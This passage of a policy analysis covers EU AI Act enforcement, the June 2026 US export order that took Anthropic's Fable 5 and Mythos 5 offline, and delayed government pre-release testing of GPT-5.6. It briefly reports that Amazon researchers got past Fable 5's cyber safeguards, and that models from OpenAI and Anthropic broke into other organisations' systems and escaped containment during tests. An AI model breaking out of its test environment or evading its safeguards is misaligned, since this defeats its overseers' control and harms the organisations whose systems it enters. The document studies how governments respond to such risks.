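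These duties leave open questions such as how to test for loss of control and who should do it. The code fills in the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its safety and security chapter only to providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code.

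| Date | What the timetable set or what happened |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The code came out ten weeks late, but the later deadlines did not change. Developers therefore had 23 days from seeing the final text to meet the duties it explained.

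### What each side could threaten

Developers could refuse to sign the code, and if the leading companies had all done so, hardly anyone would have used it. Developers could also lobby for a later start. Several European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

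The Commission's main threat was to apply the law without a code. The Act also allowed it to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. A company that didn't sign the code would still have the same duties and would have to show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Refusing was therefore riskier than it had been at Seoul, where companies that didn't sign had no obligations.

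The threat was weak in the first year because the Commission could not yet demand documents or impose fines. It offered rewards instead. The news site EUbusiness reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would work closely with providers that year, especially those that followed the code. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

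Developers would have had more leverage if they had jointly refused to sign the code, because a company that refused alone would attract questions that its competitors might avoid. OpenAI announced within days of the code's publication that it would sign, which ended any chance of a united refusal.

### What changed between drafts

The drafters shortened the list of risks that developers must assess. The first draft, from November 2024, named six: cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft, from March 2025, made only the first four compulsory, and the final code did the same. Developers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion to conclude that a model does not pose them. Automated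 AI research has since become a more pressing concern, as Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 shows.

The final code kept the requirement that independent evaluators test the most advanced models. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, so a shortage of evaluators works in the developer's favour.

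It is hard to tell who won these changes. Developers had pressed for a lighter code, but the drafters also heard from other groups and may have wanted a shorter list because it was easier to apply.

### Who signed

The Commission set no deadline for signing but asked developers to do so before 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google and Anthropic had not yet stated a position. On 1 August the Commission named 26 signatories, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, which had wanted the law postponed. The requested date had no legal force, but it seems to have prompted some late decisions.

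Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Refusing to sign put Meta at little immediate risk because its newest large models, the Llama 4 family, had come out in April 2025 and did not have to comply with the Act until August 2027. But the refusal did not exempt Meta's later models from the Act.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That chapter matters most to anyone mainly concerned with catastrophic risks. xAI had to show in its own way that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

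Signing the code did not always require much. IBM and Mistral both signed without having published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so a company with smaller models could sign it without changing how it worked. The European Commission lists no major Chinese developer as a signatory.

### Models released before August 2025

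Under the transition rule, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In principle, a developer could therefore gain time by launching a model in July 2025 instead of August.

There is little sign that the rule affected release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify, although it could have aimed for a date a week earlier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, in time to qualify, but companies launch models every month, and no public evidence links that date to the rule.

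The extra time probably helped developers little. Nobody could enforce even the duties on new models before August 2026, so the rule gave older models only one more year of protection, and developers would have replaced many of them by then. Signatories also had to set up procedures for their next models. A developer seeking to use the rule might have gained more by arguing that a new version was still the old model than by rushing a launch.

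### Postponement as a bargaining move

Companies that wanted a delay had more success with the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reports that in September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay, while the Commission was considering a proposal to "stop the clock". The EU then adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates.

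The difference probably arose because preparations were further along for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies could plausibly argue that they did not know how to comply. Developers of general-purpose models had been able to use the code since July 2025, and their duties had already begun. Those that signed the code had also weakened their own case for a delay.

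If legislators failed to pass the Omnibus by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would begin as planned. This gave leverage to legislators who wanted to add something to the package, because anyone who wanted the delay needed a deal by then and those content with the original dates could wait. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned that adding new prohibited practices would push adoption closer to August. Legislators still added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to The National Law Review, the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the delayed duties.

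Postponing one deadline also makes the others less believable. A company that expects another postponement has a reason to delay preparing, and if enough companies delay, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponing again.

### The Commission starts to enforce

Before August 2026 the Commission could examine the most advanced models only if their developers agreed. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, a Commission spokesman said in a report carried by the US radio station KFGO. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said developers would have to provide information and, where necessary, access from August.

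The Commission can now also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even so, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers to be used if needed.

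A fine of 3% of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a large developer might prefer paying it to accepting a long delay to its main model. A ban from the European market could cost the developer far more, but would also hurt European businesses that use the model. Virkkunen told journalists that Europe needed its own models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. While that dependence lasts, developers have reason to doubt that the Commission would order a withdrawal.

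The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, which the code had partly left them to decide. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, as dpa reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

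That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission about those incidents before the public knew, officials said in a report published by Euronext. But in November Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

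#### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers believe this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

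If courts accept the official's reading, the Commission could penalise a developer after a model escapes but might not be able to order better containment beforehand. It can still ask developers about containment. In August it asked, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, and a developer that gave a misleading answer would risk a fine. The exemption is a more serious problem for models that stay in testing for months, because the Commission's clearest powers begin when a model reaches the market.

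#### Pressure for stronger action

Some critics wanted the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in late November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety.

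The Commission had procedures for going beyond requests for information. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. The AI Office was then still analysing the replies to its August questions.

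## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

By early December 2026 the European Commission had the power to take a model off the market but had not used it. The US Commerce Department had in effect taken models off the market in June, three days after a launch, under export rules not written for AI services. Anthropic took its two newest models offline worldwide. It brought them back online after adding a safeguard and promising closer cooperation with the government, so an outsider won safety terms after a release.

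### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this on 11 June during a call on another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

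A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned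 the next day.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department had often sent them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to control exports to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national.

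US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian programmer working in Seattle therefore counted as a foreign user unless she had permanent residence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the only way to obey immediately was to cut off everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked for identity documents and kept its American customers. But according to Axios, when Amodei called Lutnick that night to say that the order would mean taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

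The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, two weeks into the repair work, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff from the order for Mythos 5.

#### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither was an obvious fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied worldwide. An export-control expert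 told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the emerging-technology power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The harder question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the model never leaves the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

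The department could have argued that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the US the machine-readable version of a program as an export. With enough work, someone could reconstruct the original source code from that version. Rozenshtein suggested a better argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. He called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but thought a ban on all access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were actually inadequate.

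#### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

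Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters, according to S&P Global (2026). That explains why those departments had not signed off, but it does not settle whether the bureau could skip the process in the Act. Many agencies took part after the order, and their heads approved Anthropic's fixes one by one. The government did much of its reviewing while the models were offline, so each extra meeting prolonged the shutdown.

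### Recklessness or overreaction

A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other officials said that they had spent hours asking the company to act and that the controls were a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

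Officials already distrusted Anthropic. That spring it had given them a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and they had approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspicions of this kind were part of the reason for the June order.

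Anthropic's side said that the first call included a demand and a time limit but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that one narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that nobody could launch a new model if the government treated every developer this way. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including competitors', could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

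These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may have offered to work on a repair while keeping Fable 5 online, which officials could describe as a refusal and the company as cooperation. The 90-minute limit made a compromise unlikely. In the Turkish experiment described earlier, short deadlines did the most damage when the first proposals were far apart. Here, the two sides disagreed about whether there was a serious problem.

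On the technical question, most of the public evidence supports Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report and ran the comparison with other models itself. A US official said the government had run its own tests.

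Officials also worried about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. It had the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself had called those abilities too dangerous for general release. Amazon's report convinced officials that someone would soon get past the safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A small failure in the safeguards is more worrying when the model behind them is more dangerous, so it made some sense to treat Fable 5 more strictly than its competitors. It is much less clear that this justified shutting the model down within hours.

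### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The table combines this list with Anthropic's own post, which describes its side of the settlement in more detail.

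| Term | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier for screening requests | It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic | The government's own test results |
| Detecting risks and reporting misuse | Anthropic will investigate significant failures of its safeguards quickly and tell officials | Any time limit, and which failures count |
| Protocols for current and future models | Both sides will work on them | Their content |
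| Earlier government testing | Officials can test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | How long they get, and whether an objection would stop a launch |
| Joint research | Anthropic will provide dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of compute | The amount |
| Industry standard | Anthropic will help develop a voluntary one | Its content |

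The classifier is the most definite of these terms, but it may have done the least for public safety. If weaker models could produce the same results, an attacker could use one of those instead. The classifier also made Fable 5 less useful by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the company's first changes.

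Earlier testing could matter more, since it would apply to models that might be much more dangerous. But the government had already been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, and the company acknowledged that its list combined existing work with new proposals. The new parts seem to be broader access, more staff and more compute. As with OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, part of what the government obtained was a promise to continue existing work.

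Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This gives the Commerce Department a faster remedy than California's attorney general has against OpenAI, because the department can act without first persuading a judge. Anyone can compare OpenAI's conduct with the agreement California published, but the public knows too little about Anthropic's promises to judge whether the company has kept them. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for a new order and provides no hearing or appeal.

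The government also kept some influence that the letter does not mention. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give anyone access to Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with officials before expanding access to its other partners. It had good reason to consult them first, because a government order had just taken two of its models offline.

### Why both sides settled

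The shutdown probably cost Anthropic less in immediate sales than the headlines suggested. Its older models stayed online, so many customers could keep working. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several subscription plans at no extra cost until 22 June, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Those subscribers lost ten days of a promised trial, but Anthropic lost little subscription revenue in that time. It did lose revenue from businesses that paid by use, and some of them may have decided they should not depend on one developer.

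The bigger danger was to Anthropic's planned stock listing. The company had announced on 1 June, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion, that it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and it was considering listing as early as October. Buyers would pay less for a company whose best product the government could switch off. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect by running the same forecasts before and after Lutnick lifted the order. Its median estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, and its latest plausible listing date moved from April 2028 into 2027. These are only one firm's estimates, but they suggest that the order hurt Anthropic mainly by making a very bad outcome more likely.

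A long shutdown would also have hurt the government, even though it did not lose revenue. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that lasting restrictions would be bad for American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). An analyst told Fortune that foreign customers might turn to models made in their own countries. The Trump administration wanted the world to use American AI instead of Chinese AI, but it had just shown foreign customers that it could cut them off within hours. The order also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it defensively, to repair their own software.

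The legal doubts put pressure on the government as well, though slowly. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. It might have had a strong case of its own, but a lawsuit could take months and would have harmed the talks, and breaking the order in the meantime risked criminal penalties. But the longer the order lasted, the more likely a judge was to rule on it, and a defeat would have weakened the government's threats against every other developer. Withdrawing the order made such a ruling less likely.

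The final terms were a compromise. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knew how to build them. The government settled for a fix that almost always blocked one technique, while Anthropic still maintained that a completely secure model was "probably impossible". Anthropic, which had at first called the order a misunderstanding, retrained its safeguards and offered staff and compute.

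A change of negotiator may have helped. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder with technical expertise, met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei took a "hands-off role". But another source told Axios that nobody had replaced Amodei. Lutnick addressed his last letter to Brown.

### What an order before launch would have changed

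Officials could have acted before 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told them about the launch several times and they had not objected. Another source close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks before the order, the administration had threatened to impose them. But that threat was about who could use Mythos. Amazon's researchers had not yet reported the weakness in Fable 5, and the thousands of hours of testing Anthropic had arranged with the US and British governments and others had not led anyone to stop the launch.

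An order before launch might therefore have tightened control over Mythos customers without producing a new classifier for Fable 5. Developing the classifier would have required finding the weakness earlier, perhaps by having Amazon's team test the finished safeguards a few weeks before launch. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the launch brought in more testers, who gave the government a reason to act, but by then acting was more disruptive.

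If the weakness had come to light in May, both sides could have dealt with it more easily. Anthropic would have postponed a launch instead of withdrawing a product, no customer would have lost access, and foreign governments would have had less to complain about. Officials might not have needed an order, since OpenAI agreed later in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 when they asked. An order under the same export rules would have raised the same legal doubts, but no customers could have sued over lost access.

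The government would not necessarily have won better terms, however. A postponed launch would have alarmed investors less than a public shutdown, so Anthropic might have conceded less for each week of delay. But the government could have held out longer, because a delay would have harmed it very little. In the earlier invented example of a hosted model, the developer doubted that a government would suspend a service that customers relied on. In June the government did suspend one, probably in part because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and people could go back to older models. The same order would have been much harder to carry out in December, after businesses had built products on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the order, but that threat weakens as use of the model spreads.

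By acting after launch, the government also made its threats to other developers more believable. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models with the government voluntarily. But the main tool was a complete shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the US needed a standard way to assess such problems and remedies in proportion to them. Switching off Fable 5's riskiest functions for a fixed period while they were repaired would have harmed both sides less than a worldwide shutdown. Officials could also have threatened the same remedy again over a smaller problem, when few developers would believe a threat of another full recall.

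## Pre-release testing by governments and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

The US government acted against Fable 5 only after the public had begun using it. Later the same month, before GPT-5.6 launched, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release, and OpenAI agreed. The company gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and released it to everyone on 9 July. No law clearly required OpenAI to wait, and a presidential order of 2 June had presented government testing as voluntary.

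### Testing by agreement

At first, governments could test unreleased models only if developers let them. Most of the developers that promised pre-release access around the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England had reportedly not given it to the UK's AI Safety Institute by April 2024. The institute could complain publicly, but this risked making the companies less willing to share anything. It could not delay a launch, so developers lost very little by refusing.

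The US made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that three more companies joined in May 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms. The agreements are with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that later checked Anthropic's repairs to Fable 5. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's evaluators can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what someone who got past the safeguards could do.

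By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI's April safety report on GPT-5.5 lists tests of the model's cyber abilities by both CAISI and the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. So before June, OpenAI was used to government testing but not to waiting for the government's permission to launch.

CAISI's testers could report a serious problem to the developer and other officials, but they could not require the developer to fix it, and Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing. But CAISI belongs to the same department as the bureau that enforces export controls, and an order from that department took Fable 5 offline. This gave developers a reason to cooperate with the testers, and perhaps to worry about what the testers would pass on.

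### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the order against Anthropic. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order gives the government 30.

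The order applies to "covered frontier models". Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber abilities and after consulting other officials. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Developers can ask for a decision while they are still developing a model.

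The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. The government's access could begin on 1 September, which is 44 days before the public launch. A company with no partner stage would have no such date to count from, and the order does not cover that case.

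"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. The developer sets the date from which officials count, and the order does not let officials delay a launch if they find a problem or need more time.

Taking part is voluntary. The order directed officials to design a framework "with AI developers" and said that section should not be read as permitting a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But a later clause preserves any authority agencies already have by law. The order therefore did not bar Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic, which relied on export-control law.

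Officials had 60 days to write the framework. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that with three days left, it was still unclear how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really decline. The White House finished on time and arranged to brief companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If so, officials had only loosely followed the instruction to design the framework with developers.

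### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the government's request on 24 June. The request came out of conversations with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), it was the first such request made to an American AI company before a launch.

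Two days later OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access to a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Two accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it sent officials a list. But Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". His version is probably more accurate, because he also complained in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes him as writing that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

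CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 7 July the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that OpenAI was already extending the preview to other countries when it confirmed the launch date.

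The arrangement went further than the executive order in several ways, as the table shows. It also came five weeks before the framework was ready.

| Question | The order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When do officials test? | For up to 30 days before partners get the model | At least partly while partners were using it |
| Who picks the early partners? | The developer and officials together | Officials approved each one, on Altman's account |
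| Does the public launch need approval? | No | The Commerce Department gave approval, on Axios' account |

Axios identifies the testers but does not describe what they tested. The requests came from officials concerned with cybersecurity, and OpenAI's results show what might have worried them. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack. It did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety policy.

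#### Whether the safeguards changed

OpenAI published one safety report at the start of the preview, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), and another at the public launch, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The later report describes a "more conservative approach" and states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Neither statement is among the main points of the earlier report, so OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards in between.

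The evidence for this is weak, however. The tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, not with the version that partners used in June, so the stricter safeguards could have been there from the start. OpenAI had also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. By July it offered users an easy way to send a blocked request to a less capable model, which made the safeguards less disruptive. Even if OpenAI did tighten them, the two reports do not show that it did so because of CAISI's tests.

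The government clearly obtained a delay, a say over early customers and time for more tests, but it is much less certain that the model became safer as a result.

### Why OpenAI agreed to a voluntary request

When Altman spoke to his staff, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for twelve days. OpenAI employees worried that the action against Anthropic could disrupt OpenAI's launch schedule, according to Mint, citing Bloomberg. Altman told them that the company had to work with the administration on whatever officials wanted for future models, even when it disagreed. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. If that call took place, OpenAI was not free to refuse the request, even though it was formally voluntary.

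A rough calculation shows how the order against Anthropic could have changed OpenAI's decision. GPT-5.6's public launch came 13 days after the preview began, while Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. Suppose OpenAI expected a shutdown of the same length if it ignored the request, and that a lost day did it equal harm before and after launch. It would then do better to wait if it put the chance of a shutdown above 13/19, or about 68%. If a lost day did twice as much harm after launch, because customers had built products on the model and investors would be alarmed, the threshold would fall to about 34%. Before 12 June OpenAI could reasonably have put the chance close to zero, since the government had never ordered such a shutdown, but afterwards either figure was believable.

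This calculation overstates what OpenAI lost by agreeing, because the company could still sell to its 20 partners. The delay also came at a good time for OpenAI. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, did not return until 1 July, so OpenAI's customers could not switch to it for the first five days of the preview.

The lack of rules also helped the government. Companies did not know which officials to brief, what technical information to give them or how far ahead of a launch to do it, according to the Bloomberg report. A developer that follows a published procedure can argue that it has done what the government asked, but if there is no procedure, its safest course is to wait for a senior official to approve the launch.

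OpenAI might have agreed without any threat. It had cooperated with government testers since 2024, and it wanted to influence the framework officials were writing. Its announcement also gives a safety reason for a phased release: tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 two months earlier, after government tests, without a comparable request to restrict it. GPT-5.6 was more capable, which could explain some of the difference. The request also came while Fable 5 was offline. That timing and the employees' worries make it likely that the shutdown explains a good deal of the rest.

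OpenAI agreed to the preview as a single, temporary step. It wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as the "strongest path" to a wide launch within weeks. Altman did not object to testing itself, which is little burden to a developer if it fits into the existing schedule. Approving individual customers gave officials influence over the company's sales.

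### What testers could do in 30 days

A short test period helps only if testers can find a problem and the developer can fix it before the period ends. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long a fix takes. Lutnick withdrew his order after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier and, according to Techopedia, CAISI had verified that it worked.

If another repair also took 18 days, testers with 30 days would have to find the flaw in the first 12. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would be too short for the repair alone, while the 90 days in the May draft would leave 72 to find the flaw. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry but also spent part of the 18 days negotiating.

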